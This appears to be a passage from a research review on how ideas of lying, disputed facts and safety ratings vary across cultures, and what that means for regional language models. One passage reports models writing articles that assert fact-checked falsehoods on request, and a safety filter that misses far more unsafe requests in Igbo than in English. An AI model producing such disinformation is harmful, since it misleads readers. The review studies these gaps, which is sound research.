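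To test whether the Mopan word *tus* simply means "falsehood", Danziger asked some participants whether *tus* was good, bad or in between. Eight of nine Mopan speakers said bad. Of 13 Americans asked about lying, five said bad and eight said in between. This is not conclusive, since people asked about falsehoods in general may think first of deliberate ones. Comments from two Mopan participants are stronger evidence. They separately suggested that God had put the brother on the road so that the wife would not have lied to her mother, which suggests that they thought an innocent mistake could still taint her morally.

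Danziger attributes the result to Mopan ideas about blame and speech. The Mopan judge wrongdoing more by the damage done than by the wrongdoer's intent, and they regard false speech as an offence against *tzik*, a religious idea of respect. They often use words for believing and wanting, but do not treat these states as excuses. When Danziger told a friend that the events in Disney's *The Jungle Book* had not really happened, the friend was shocked and seemed to think the film must be *tus*.

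The study had 28 participants, too few for precise percentages, but chance is very unlikely to have produced such a reversal. The two groups also differed in more than culture. The Americans had been to college and wrote down their answers in a group, while the Mopan speakers were farmers who rarely had more than primary schooling and answered aloud, one at a time. Danziger chose such different groups deliberately, and thought it possible that educated Mopan speakers would answer much as the Americans did.

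Erut found a different pattern in Shuar and Achuar villages in the Ecuadorian Amazon. In one story, Carl promises to attend a meeting across the river, but a flood stops him. In another, a doctor tells a couple that their daughter has cancer and will die within six months, but she is still alive a year later. A statistical model of the answers estimated a 30% chance that a villager would say Carl had lied and a 90% chance that a villager would say the doctor had. Erut also put versions of the two stories to 1,950 people in 13 other populations, including other Ecuadorians, and none showed a significant difference of this kind.

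Erut and colleagues changed the stories to rule out other explanations. They replaced the doctor with a shaman, varied the accuracy of his tests, and made a broken promise lead to a child's death. The villagers' answers still depended mainly on whether the speaker had made a promise or a prediction. When a man said he was sure it would rain the next day and it did not, the estimated chance that a villager would say he had lied was 96%. In several stories about predictions, most villagers said both that the speaker had lied and that he had believed what he said.

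Erut suggests that the villagers combine a strict rule, that people should state flatly only what they know, with a particular view of the future. Many Shuar and Achuar people think that some individuals can glimpse the future in dreams or visions, so a failed prediction would show that the speaker claimed knowledge he did not have. A promise states only an intention, and a flood can excuse the speaker for not carrying it out. The villagers may instead think that ordinary people cannot know the future at all, in which case any flat prediction breaks the rule. Researchers could test this by asking about predictions that come true, which the villagers would count as lies only if they hold this second view.

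The interviews were in Spanish and used *mentir*, the same word for lying that other Ecuadorians use. A model trained on Ecuadorian Spanish in general could therefore get the villagers' judgements wrong even if it had learned the language perfectly.

### Is the difference one of scale?

These findings suggest that large, industrial countries share one idea of lying, and that real differences appear mainly in small-scale societies. The evidence on verdicts largely fits this explanation. People in ten countries gave similar answers about misleading statements, and people in three gave similar answers about good reasons. Only Mopan and Shuar-Achuar villagers reversed the answers that everyone else gave.

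But small-scale societies also differ from one another in what they count as a lie. Shuar and Achuar villagers mostly excused Carl for missing his meeting. When a distressed neighbour of Danziger's Mopan hostess vowed to take the early bus to a friend's funeral and then did not appear, the hostess said she had lied. Senft (2008), in *The Case*, reports that the Trobriand Islanders of Papua New Guinea ordinarily talk in a register called *biga sopa*, which covers joking, lying and indirect speech that the speaker does not vouch for. Trobriand listeners do not assume that speakers stand behind the literal truth of their words, though Mopan listeners may hold them to it. The size of a society probably matters less than its ideas about blame, knowledge and what speaking commits a person to.

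The agreement among large countries may also be partly due to how researchers find participants. Kneer recruited people through websites for online work, and Erut's 13 comparison populations came from an online survey company. Such people may resemble one another more than they resemble their neighbours. The Russian results weakly support this. Russians living in the West, recruited online, rated lies much as the British did, while the students in Moscow differed slightly. Few of these studies specifically recruited farmers or people with little schooling in China, Mexico or the United States, who might answer differently.

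### Is the difference one of morals?

Another explanation is that people everywhere mean much the same by "lie" but disagree about when a lie is wrong. Reins and colleagues found some support for this. Both groups of Russians judged the deceptions less bad than the British did, even though the Russians living in the West gave the same lie ratings as the British. Erut cites a comparison by Chen and colleagues in which Chinese participants were stricter than Americans about calling a false statement a lie, yet less inclined to condemn it.

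Judgements of a lie also depend on who is lying to whom. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a study of parents who lie to their children to make them behave. Chinese parents did this more often than American parents and approved of it more, but they disapproved more of lying by children. *Culture and Moral Evaluations of Lies and Truths* reports that children aged 5 to 11 from several cultural groups differed by group in how they rated truths and lies told out of politeness, modesty or loyalty to a group, or as part of Persian taarof.

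Most research on the morality of lying compares one Eastern country with one Western country, so any difference could come from wealth or schooling as easily as from culture. A comparison of China, Singapore and Canada can partly separate these causes, because Singapore shares much of its cultural heritage with China but is about as rich as Canada.

Research on polite falsehoods in Ecuador shows how easily a difference in what people find acceptable can be mistaken for a difference in what they count as a lie. In *The Spanish notion of Lie*, Hardin (2010) concluded that Ecuadorian Spanish speakers and English speakers have much the same idea of a typical lie but give its elements different weight. Hardin also concluded that culture matters most for social lies. Weissman and Terkourafi took this study to show that Ecuadorians did not consider a polite statement a lie. But according to Erut,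 Hardin's participants rated Sam's thanks for the party as the second clearest lie of the eight stories, ahead of Katerina's false excuse. It also came second in most of Erut's own samples, including the Ecuadorian and American ones. Ecuadorians probably regard at least this polite statement as a lie, but may still approve of it, as many of Adha's Indonesian respondents did.

Erut's study in eleven languages also contains evidence against the moral explanation. Participants rated whether the speaker had "lied" and whether the speaker had "done something bad". In Erut's statistical model, where a larger number means a stronger effect on the ratings, the intention to deceive had an effect of 1.73 on "lied", falsity 1.44 and the speaker's belief 1.16. For "done something bad", the effects were 1.63, 0.80 and −0.06, so belief made practically no difference. The effects on "lied" varied considerably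 between populations. For "bad", they came in the same order nearly everywhere, and only isiZulu speakers in South Africa gave falsity almost as much weight as intention. If people disagreed only about morals, the effects should have varied more for "bad" than for "lied".

This result weakens the moral explanation less than it seems to, because Erut measured which features made a statement seem worse, not how severely each population judged lies. Russians and Britons could agree that deceiving someone on purpose makes Emma's answer bad and still differ about how bad it is. The stories were also mostly mild, about cakes, parties and missed tests, and none involved a parent lying to a child. Danziger's evidence is harder to reconcile with the moral explanation, because Mopan speakers disapproved of lying at least as strongly as the Americans did but applied the word to different statements.

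Neither explanation covers all the evidence. Differences over what counts as a lie are largest in a few small communities and modest elsewhere. Between large countries, there is better evidence for differences in how severely people judge a lie and which relationships excuse it.

### What a model's honesty rules would have to vary

If only small-scale societies have a different idea of lying, a developer could use the same honesty rules in Germany, Japan and Chile. These would require the model to have good grounds for what it says and not to mislead people with literally true statements. For Mopan or Shuar-Achuar users, the model would also have to be stricter about its own mistakes. English speakers accept "I believed it at the time" as an excuse for an error, but a Mopan user might not. If a model told people in a Shuar village, without qualification, that it would rain and the day stayed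 dry, it might seem to have lied, even if it had relied on an excellent forecast.

Local speakers already have ways to avoid this. Danziger notes that a Mopan wife would normally mark her statement as someone else's words, as an English speaker might say, "He says he is going to see his brother." A model could likewise name the forecaster and give the chance of rain. Users in Berlin or Santiago would hardly object to such an answer, so a developer could apply the stricter rule everywhere without a separate model.

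If people differ mainly about when lying is wrong, the model could keep one definition of a lie but would have to vary its moral advice. It could say in every country that Sam lied to his hostess. When asked whether he should have, it might give courtesy more weight in Indonesia than in a place where people expect frankness, if the developer's rules allow answers to differ by country. It could also help an Indonesian user write a gracious thank-you note for a dull evening without flattering the user with falsehoods, because people who approve of a guest's white lie do not necessarily want one from a machine. None of these experiments asked people how honest a chatbot should be, so a developer would have to ask local users.

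## Claims accepted as fact in one country and disputed in another

People who agree on what "true" means and what counts as a lie can still disagree about who invented the radio. Russia celebrates Alexander Popov every year on Radio Day, while Italy credits Guglielmo Marconi. Such cases matter for regional models because they look like plain questions of fact, which one might expect a model to answer the same way everywhere.

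### Disputes, errors and ignorance

A factual claim is disputed between two countries if schools, newspapers or officials in one treat it as settled while well-informed people in the other reject it or consider it open. This differs from an error, such as dating Marconi's work to the eighteenth century, which conflicts with evidence that both sides accept. It also differs from ignorance, because a person who has never heard of Popov takes no side on his claim to have invented radio. Disagreement about which of the two men deserves a statue is a difference of values if both sides agree on everything the men did.

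To tell these apart, one can ask what would remain if both people read the same records. Errors and ignorance should largely disappear. Differences of values could remain, and so could disputes, which often depend on a definition or legal rule that the records do not supply. In practice the categories overlap. For example, a Russian pupil who has only heard of Popov repeats one side of a dispute out of ignorance of the other. The two sides are also not always equally strong, because a government can keep defending a claim that most experts reject.

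People who write factual tests for models also have to separate disputed claims from settled facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of models from how many facts they know, sorts questions on which a good model may differ from the official answer. Some need only a corrected answer or more precise wording. For example, a film centre in Tangier has three founders, so the test accepts any of them. But the answer key placed Loaita Cay, one of the Spratly Islands, in Vietnam, although China and the Philippines also claim it. Correcting the key could not resolve this, so the question was dropped.

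### Printing and Crimea

China credits Bi Sheng with inventing printing with movable type, and Germany credits Johannes Gutenberg, who worked four centuries later. Historical evidence can settle roughly when each man worked and what he made, but which achievement counts as the invention of printing depends on the definition. Bi Sheng has the better claim if it means the first use of separate characters that a printer can rearrange, and Gutenberg does if it means the press and metal type that spread books across Europe. Korea has a claim too, but Koreans attach it mainly to the *Jikji*, an early book printed with metal type, rather than to a person, so asking "Who invented printing?" leaves it out.

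The dispute over Crimea is a legal one. Observers can establish both that Russia has controlled the peninsula, including its police and courts, since 2014 and that Crimea is internationally recognised as Ukrainian. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared Russian and Ukrainian state media, meaning news outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. Russian outlets stressed who holds territory, while Ukrainian outlets stressed who has the legal right to it. In English, Russian outlets wrote that "the Crimea peninsula rejoined Russia" and Ukrainian outlets that "Russia annexed Ukraine's Crimea peninsula".

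Both sentences describe the same change of control, but they imply different views of whether it was lawful. "Crimea is part of Russia" can therefore be true if it means that Russia governs Crimea and false if it means that Russia has legal title to it. International law has rules about borders, so the legal question is not a matter of taste, but answering it requires applying those rules as well as looking at what happened.

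### Who gets the credit, and in which language

In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle 21 disputes over inventions and discoveries. In June 2026 they questioned eleven models, five Chinese, five American and one European, in twelve languages. Some questions were open, such as "Who invented the radio?" Others named two claimants, in varying order, such as "Who invented the radio, Popov or Marconi?" They put each question to each model five times and collected about 75,900 answers.

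Two of the eleven models then coded the answers, except their own. They marked an answer as an erasure if it presented one claimant's claim as settled fact and mentioned no rival, and they listed every claimant it named. The two coders agreed about erasure in 97.0% of cases and about which claimants were named in 98.4%. No person checked a sample of their work, so mistakes that both coders made would have gone unnoticed.

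Only 4.6% of answers were erasures, which credited one claimant without acknowledging a rival or any doubt. Another 34.9% favoured one claimant but acknowledged one or the other, and 60.5% presented the credit as contested. Erasure was most common when a famous English-speaking claimant had a lesser-known foreign rival. The rate was 23.6% for insulin, where Frederick Banting of Canada is better known than the Romanian Nicolae Paulescu, but only 0.8% for radio.

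Naming two claimants in the question reduced erasure from 11.2% to 3.1%. Part of this drop comes from the measure itself, because an answer that mentions a rival does not count as an erasure even if it dismisses him, as in "the Wright brothers, not Santos-Dumont". Users can bring a rival into the answer by naming him, but the result does not show that the model then gives his claim more weight.

To measure the effect of language, Guey and colleagues assigned each claimant the main language of the country that champions him. They compared how often the models named him in that language and in the other eleven.

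| Claimant | Dispute | Associated language | Named in that language | Named in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popov | Radio | Russian | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng | Printing | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
| Santos-Dumont | Aeroplane | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
| Reis | Telephone | German | 65% | 51% |
| Meucci | Telephone | Italian | 89% | 83% |
| Paulescu | Insulin | Romanian | 68% | 69% |
| Wright brothers | Aeroplane | English | 99% | 98% |
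| Mansfield | Magnetic resonance imaging | English | 98% | 94% |

Asking in the language associated with a claimant helped most when the claimant came from outside the English-speaking world. The models named the Wright brothers almost every time in any language, so asking in English could add little. In a statistical model that controlled for answer length and the claimant's prominence, asking in the associated language raised the odds of naming the claimant by about 80%. The average gain was 6.3 percentage points, so Popov's gain of 37 points was exceptional.

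Some of the smaller gains may mean little. The researchers included magnetic resonance imaging as a control, because its main claimants are all associated with English and no language should favour one nation's version. The models still named Peter Mansfield four points more often in English. Antonio Meucci's gain in Italian was only slightly larger, at six points, but Popov's was far too large to dismiss in the same way. The models named Paulescu no more often in Romanian, so using a country's language does not always favour its claimant.

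Mentioning Popov more often in Russian does not amount to rejecting Marconi's claim, since almost every answer about the radio included a rival or some doubt. Users in Moscow and London would therefore mostly get accounts that differ in emphasis but don't contradict each other.

### How a language brings its own version

Language models probably give different answers about who invented radio because their training text differs between languages. A Soviet campaign promoted Popov as the inventor, and schools, museums and newspapers then repeated the claim, mostly in Russian. Pretraining on these pages, along with text in many other languages, makes a model more likely to produce Popov's name after a Russian phrase about the invention of radio than after an English one. A model asked in Russian also usually answers in Russian, which makes the names and phrases common in Russian text more likely.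 The model may have learned Popov's and Marconi's claims equally well and still mention one more readily.

A substantial share of the text in a language can come from one side of a dispute, such as state media. Li and colleagues searched a large public collection of web text for pages from state outlets. These outlets supplied 17.8% of the pages in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian, but only 1.0% in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese, which have much more text from other sources.

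Counting pages by website misses text that other sites have copied. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, looked instead for shared wording. They found that 1.64% of Chinese documents in another public collection overlapped heavily with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. The share ranged from about 3% to 24% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites.

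Waight and colleagues also tested whether such text changes a model's answers. They continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an older open model, on three kinds of Chinese text: news scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on similar topics, and ordinary web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects. The scripted articles also affected answers in other languages, but less. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered no and described China as a democracy. A version trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages still described China as an autocracy, so the difference came from the text's content rather than its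 language.

This is the best evidence for the mechanism, because the researchers changed the text themselves. Commercial models show the pattern that the mechanism would be expected to produce. When GPT-3.5 answered the same questions about China in Chinese and in English, human judges found the Chinese version more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, they chose the Chinese version about half the time. Across 37 countries, the less free a country's press was, the more favourably models tended to describe its government in the country's own language relative to English. These models are now old, but Messing, a co-author, found that newer ones complete state media phrases from memory at substantially higher rates.

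*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to rate their agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in Ukraine, in 112 languages. Chupilkin subtracted average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones, giving a score between −100 and 100, where negative scores favour Ukraine. The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but less strongly in Russian (−45.0) than in Ukrainian (−70.5). Many of the statements concern justification or blame, so this difference involves values as well as facts.

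In the audit of inventions, the effect of language was larger for claimants whom their countries commemorate more, with holidays, statues or banknotes, as one would expect if national text matters. But Choe Yun-ui, the Korean claimant for printing, gained 11 points in Korean although the researchers found no such commemoration of him. They also tested whether models name a claimant more often in a language that has a longer Wikipedia article about him. Allowing for the article's length reduced the effect of language only slightly, from an odds ratio of 1.59 to 1.50. The amount of text about a person may therefore matter less than how writers present him. Alternatively, Wikipedia may be a poor guide to the rest of the web, since its editors often translate articles between languages.

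### Weak skill that looks like a local view

In Chupilkin's study, the balance was closest to zero in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic, at −27.3. Chupilkin mentions the country's military ties with Russia. A simpler explanation is that the models handle Sango poorly. A model that can barely process the statements would agree with both sets about equally, which would move the balance towards zero and look like a shift towards Russia. Poor language ability cannot explain the gap between Russian and Ukrainian, since models handle Russian well, but it may account for part of the worldwide pattern.

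A test of undisputed facts can show how weak skill affects a model's answers. In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) took 500 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and made four false versions of each by swapping in another person, place or thing. They had a model write all the statements in eight languages and asked five models whether each was true. The swaps were automatic, so no nation had a reason to prefer the false versions.

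A small version of Llama 3.1 correctly accepted 85% of the true statements in German and 88% in Korean. When the false statements contained a plausible substitute for the original subject, however, it rejected 56% in German and only 29% in Korean. It answered "true" to most statements in Korean, whether they were true or not. Qwen3-14B, another small model, made the opposite error and accepted only about 22% of the true statements in Korean. Because the two models erred in opposite directions, the cause is more likely to lie in how each was trained than in a distinctive view of the facts in Korean text. A researcher who tested only one of them might have blamed the Korean text.

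Llama 3.1 does not officially support Korean or Japanese, which probably explains some of its errors. Mistral Nemo, whose developer says it supports Japanese, also rejected fewer false statements in Japanese than in European languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gap, but it had an advantage because it had written the test sentences. The results show that the problem depends on the model and is not an unavoidable effect of the language.

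Models also differ between languages in how readily they write falsehoods on request. Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) collected false claims that fact-checkers had identified in eight regions for *To Lie or Not to Lie?*. They asked models in eight languages to write articles asserting these claims, and native speakers recorded whether the models complied. Llama 3.3 complied least often in English and for claims about the United States, writing 68% of the articles requested in English about US claims. In Nepali it complied more than 97% of the time for every region. If it had been repeating a Nepali version of events, the rate would probably have depended on which country the claim was about.

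The researchers then filled the same requests with the names of 195 countries and of people and places in them. Llama 3.3 wrote the English article for 65.6% of requests about the United States and 82.0% of those about Yemen. This comparison is less reliable, because changing the country can make a claim more plausible or even true. For example, one request concerned two cases of Marburg virus, which has caused outbreaks in several African countries.

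The results more likely reflect uneven safety training, since writing an article on request does not show that a model treats its content as true. Llama Guard 3, a program that screens requests before a model answers them, labelled 42.6% of these requests unsafe in English but only 9.1% in Igbo, a Nigerian language.

These studies suggest a way to tell whether a model has absorbed the local version of a disputed claim or is weak in the language. If it has absorbed the local version, its answers in that language should move towards one side of the dispute and stay the same on unrelated topics, as they did when GPT-3.5 answered questions about China. If it is weak in the language, it should also make mistakes on undisputed facts, with no national pattern. A developer who finds mistakes like these needs to improve the model's language skills rather than change its answers to disputed questions.

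### What the developer adds

Models built in different countries also differ when they answer in the same language. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. Each model then read its own description in a new conversation and rated how favourable the writer seemed towards the person. This method is closer to ordinary use than asking a model about its politics.

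The ratings varied with the language of the answer and the developer's region. Answers in Russian were more critical of the West, and answers in Chinese were friendlier to China. Buyl and colleagues found the starkest contrast between American models answering in English and Chinese models answering in Chinese. The American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably, while the Chinese models mostly favoured Soviet, Russian, North Korean and Chinese leaders. Two descriptions can differ this much without either being false, because writers choose which facts to mention and how to present them. The study therefore measures values and emphasis more than disagreement about facts.

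Buyl and colleagues could not identify the causes, since most developers do not reveal how they train their models. The effects of language and country of origin are also hard to separate. YandexGPT supports only Russian and English, so Russian text probably makes up a larger share of its training data. But Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, both American, differed considerably in English, so language and country cannot fully explain the differences.

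An earlier study, *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), separated the effect of the prompt's language more clearly from that of the developer's country. The researchers gave each model statements about tensions between the United States and China, along with a reversed version of each statement, so that a model that agreed with everything would score as neutral. Every model, including the American ones, leaned more towards China in Mandarin than in English. The developer's country had a separate effect of about the same size.

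Developers can influence a model's answers through the text they choose, their instruction data and their rules about permitted content. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes regulations that require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. *Jais 2* (2026), which presents an Arabic-centred model, includes guidelines for writing the model's instruction data on sovereignty disputes. They call for balance and a fair account of the country's claims, and for a refusal if the guidelines cannot be followed safely and accurately. Such rules can override the version most common in the pretraining text, so regional text alone does not determine a regional model's answers about a dispute.

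### One country's sources or everyone's

*This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) introduced questions about 251 disputed territories and found that models answered the same question differently in different languages. Li and colleagues later asked these questions while supplying relevant articles from state media, which gives some idea of what happens when a model relies on one country's text. In one condition, the articles came only from the country associated with the language of the question, so a Russian question about Crimea came with articles from Russian state media. In the other, they came from all the countries that claim the territory.

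All four models tested answered more consistently across languages with the mixed articles than with articles from one country. Answers varied more with articles in English, which governments often aim at foreigners, than with articles in the country's own language. The mixed articles also lowered agreement with Wikipedia the most. Li and colleagues treat this as a loss of factual accuracy, but agreement with Wikipedia is only a rough measure of accuracy when a territory is disputed.

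The models were older, and reading an article before answering is not the same as learning from it in training. Still, the result fits the training experiment on Chinese news. Training a regional model mainly on one country's news would probably push it further towards that country's side in disputes. The model could correctly tell users who governs Crimea without mentioning that the peninsula is internationally recognised as Ukrainian.

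## How raters from different countries judge offence and safety

Developers rely on people to judge offence, because records can help settle who invented printing but not whether a joke about a religion is offensive. They collect comments, chatbot replies or pictures and write guidelines for rating them. They then pay raters, often through online work websites, to mark each item as safe or unsafe or to score it on a scale. Some datasets have three raters per item and others about fifty. Developers combine each item's ratings into a single label, usually by majority vote, and use the labels to train filters that block harmful text and to test whether a language model's answers are acceptable.

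### How a majority vote can hide a region

Suppose that 30 raters judge the same comment, and most of them come from region A.

| | Raters | Said "unsafe" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 24 | 4 | 17% |
| Region B | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Everyone | 30 | 9 | 30% |

Only 30% of all raters objected, so the comment gets the label "safe". Someone who later trains a filter on the dataset sees that label, but not that 83% of the raters from region B objected, and the filter will let the comment through in region B as well. Even if all six raters from region B had objected, they would have needed ten raters from region A to agree with them to reach a majority.

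Recruiting equal numbers from each region would only partly help. With 15 raters from each and the same rates of objection, about half of the 30 would say "unsafe", so the label would depend on chance even though raters within each region mostly agreed. A developer can avoid both problems by keeping a separate label for each region, but only if the dataset records where the raters come from.

### Offensive comments in 21 countries

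A majority vote hides a region's view more often when regions differ more. In the largest comparison, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions. Each person rated 40 English social media comments from 0 ("not offensive at all") to 4 ("extremely offensive"), and at least three people from every region rated each of the 4,554 comments.

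Raters from Arab countries gave the highest average score, 1.19, followed by Latin Americans with 1.13. Raters from Oceania and from the Sinosphere (the researchers' term for China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam) gave the lowest, both averaging 0.80. Raters from sub-Saharan Africa and from India and Singapore also found more comments offensive than North Americans and Western Europeans did. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly, and the regional differences remained after the researchers controlled for age, gender or social status. Half of the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, which reduced the regional differences but did not remove them.

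Countries within a region also differed. China's average was below 0.6, while Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina were all above 1.2. Two thirds of the Chinese raters were between 30 and 50 years old, a much larger share than in most other countries, so the Chinese figure may partly reflect who took part.

Language may also have affected the results. All participants reported reading English well, but raters in North America, Oceania and Western Europe said they did not understand the comment in about 6% of cases, compared with 2% in the Sinosphere and sub-Saharan Africa. English is unlikely to be harder for Canadians than for Vietnamese, so raters in some countries may have been more reluctant to admit confusion and guessed instead.

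*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), which presents these ratings as a dataset, reports which topics divided the regions. Comments that mentioned a religion, a gender or a sexual orientation caused the most disagreement, even more than comments the researchers had picked because earlier raters disagreed about them. One comment complained about transgender athletes and blamed feminism. Most raters in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania found it offensive, while most in the other four regions did not. This split does not follow any obvious line between liberal and conservative societies. It also may not be very reliable, since a region's result for one comment could come from as few as three raters.

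### How much care and purity explain

Participants also completed a questionnaire about six moral concerns. Davani and colleagues found that two of them, care and purity, partly explained the regional differences. Care is concern about physical and emotional harm to others, and purity is concern about bodily and spiritual contamination. People who scored one point above their country's average on the five-point care scale rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. For purity, the increase was 0.05 points.

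Care and purity probably account for only a modest part of the regional gap. An earlier version of the paper (2023) notes that care varies less between regions than the other moral concerns do, so it is unlikely to explain much of the difference. Purity varies more but has little effect on the ratings. The estimated effects of region through care and purity were −0.034 and −0.007, which are small compared with the gap of 0.39 points between the highest and lowest regions.

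Davani and colleagues also conclude that moral values matter far more than region. In their statistical model, individual differences accounted for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, country for 2.9% and region for 0.7%. But moral values are only part of the 39.5%, which covers everything that distinguishes one rater from another, including how strictly each person uses the scale. The researchers found no significant effect of a country's average level of care, though with only 21 countries they could not estimate it precisely. Their best estimate, 0.27, was larger than the 0.14 for individuals, so national values may still matter.

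### Hate speech and chatbot replies

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) presents CREHate, a dataset of 1,580 English posts that keeps a separate label for each country. The researchers took 980 posts from a mainly American collection and found the other 600 using keywords suggested by people in Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa. Five raters from each of these countries and five from the United States marked each post as hate or not, and the majority view in each country became its label for that post.

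The labels from all five countries matched on 56.2% of the posts, and those from four of the five matched on another 25.5%. Labels from Australia and Britain matched on 83.7% of posts, compared with 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa.

Two groups of five people will sometimes disagree even if they come from the same town. To allow for this, Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew two random groups of five from the 25 raters of each post, regardless of country. The random groups agreed on about 81% of posts, compared with an average of 78.8% for pairs of countries. Nationality therefore reduced agreement by about two percentage points on average, and by seven between Singapore and South Africa. The effect is too large to be due to chance, but any two small groups would have disagreed about nearly as many posts. The researchers recruited the Singaporeans through a different website from everyone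 else, which may partly explain why Singapore differed from the other countries.

Two members of the team then looked for the causes of disagreement in 400 disputed posts. Sarcasm was the most common cause, followed by personal views on divisive topics. Other posts required local knowledge, such as a joke about Singapore's repeal of Section 377A, a law against sex between men. Raters who misunderstand a joke may have the same norms as those who understand it, so some of these disagreements are not about what is acceptable to say.

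In *DIASAFETY-CC*, Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar report a much larger gap. They asked three Nigerians and three Indians to relabel 1,095 short exchanges between a user and a chatbot, taken from a dataset whose original raters were mostly Western. Under the original labels, 501 exchanges were unsafe, compared with 959 under the new ones. The new label matched the original for only 55% of the exchanges. All six raters agreed with one another and with the original label on 32.6% of them.

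Judging by the raters' written reasons, one cause may be that many of them expected the chatbot to object when a user made a racist remark or swore, and took a neutral reply as agreement. They marked 99% of exchanges in the category of biased opinions as unsafe, compared with 44% in the original. They also objected when a chatbot gave medical suggestions, even if it said it was unsure.

Part of the gap comes from the method. A three-three tie among the six new raters counted as "unsafe". In two of the five categories, including the one with medical advice, software had produced most of the original labels, so the comparison there is largely between people and software. The new raters also had to give a reason for each label, which may have led them to look harder for problems. The biased-opinion category is better evidence because it has human labels on both sides. But six volunteers cannot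 represent Nigeria and India, and the three Nigerians hardly agreed among themselves, scoring 0.19 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is complete agreement.

### Grouping countries by their values

These studies use different countries, questions and scales, so their results are hard to combine. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) applied one method to eight datasets to test whether a rater's culture helps to predict safety ratings once age, gender and ethnicity are known.

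They defined culture using a map by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, which places countries on two axes according to answers to the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance and political participation. Together they explain over 70% of the variation between countries in the survey. Countries with similar positions and histories form cultural zones, such as the Confucian, African-Islamic and English-speaking zones. The zones do not always follow geography, and the Philippines, for example, is in the Latin America zone.

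Saakyan and colleagues searched conference papers and the citations of well-known safety datasets, and found 1,062 candidate records. Only eight were datasets that linked ratings to both the raters' demographics and their country of birth, residence or nationality. Many of the 1,062 records may not have been rater datasets at all, so the share of rater datasets with this information may be higher than 1%. Still, the information is rare, and without it nobody can check a dataset for the problem in the example of regions A and B.

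Two of the eight datasets, DIVE and CulturalFrames, contain ratings of computer-generated images. PRISM and DICES-990 contain ratings of conversations with chatbots. NLPositionality, D3CODE and CREHate cover hateful or offensive text, and Severity covers how upsetting people find 66 kinds of harmful content. None of the eight has a pool of raters balanced by both culture and all the standard demographics.

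### The statistical model

Raters differ in strictness and items differ in how harmful they are, so a simple comparison of averages can mislead. Saakyan and colleagues used a multilevel model, which estimates the effects of raters, items and groups at the same time. With demographics and cultural zone included, it is:

Hᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁·Eᵢ + β₂·Aᵢ + β₃·Gᵢ + β₄·Cᵢ + uᵢ + vⱼ + εᵢⱼ

- Hᵢⱼ is the harmfulness rating that rater i gives to item j.
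- β₀ is the expected rating of an average item by a chosen reference group, such as young men in the English-speaking zone.
- Eᵢ, Aᵢ and Gᵢ record the rater's ethnicity, age group and gender. β₁, β₂ and β₃ measure how far each group's ratings lie above or below those of the reference group.
- Cᵢ records the rater's cultural zone, and β₄ measures how far each zone's ratings differ from those of the reference zone.
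- uᵢ is the rater's personal tendency to give higher or lower ratings than others with the same background. The model assumes that these tendencies follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ²(rater).
- vⱼ is how much more or less harmful item j seems than the average item, and also follows a normal distribution.
- εᵢⱼ is whatever remains, including one person's special reaction to one item.

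For yes-or-no ratings, the same sum without εᵢⱼ predicts the logarithm of the odds that the rater says "unsafe".

The researchers compared how well the model fitted the data with and without the zone term, Cᵢ. If zones matter, the model should fit significantly better with Cᵢ. The variance of uᵢ should also shrink, because Cᵢ would account for some of the strictness previously attributed to individuals.

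| Dataset | Raters | Reduction in variance between raters: zones alone | Further reduction when zones join demographics | Significantly better fit than demographics alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalFrames | 379 | 18.4% | 18.5% | Yes |
| DICES-990 | 119 | 7.6% | 6.5% | Yes |
| D3CODE | 4,309 | 5.2% | 4.8% | Yes |
| Severity | 1,416 | 3.3% | 3.2% | Yes |
| DIVE | 636 | 2.6% | −0.3% | No |
| NLPositionality | 505 | 1.7% | 2.1% | No |
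| PRISM | 1,303 | 1.4% | 1.1% | Yes |
| CREHate | 1,039 | 0.4% | 1.1% | Yes |

On average, zones alone reduced the variance between raters by 5.1%, about as much as age, gender and ethnicity together (5.3%). Adding zones to a model that already included these demographics reduced it by another 4.6%. The fit improved in six of the eight datasets. NLPositionality, one of the two exceptions, had little chance of showing an effect because 97% of its raters came from a single zone.

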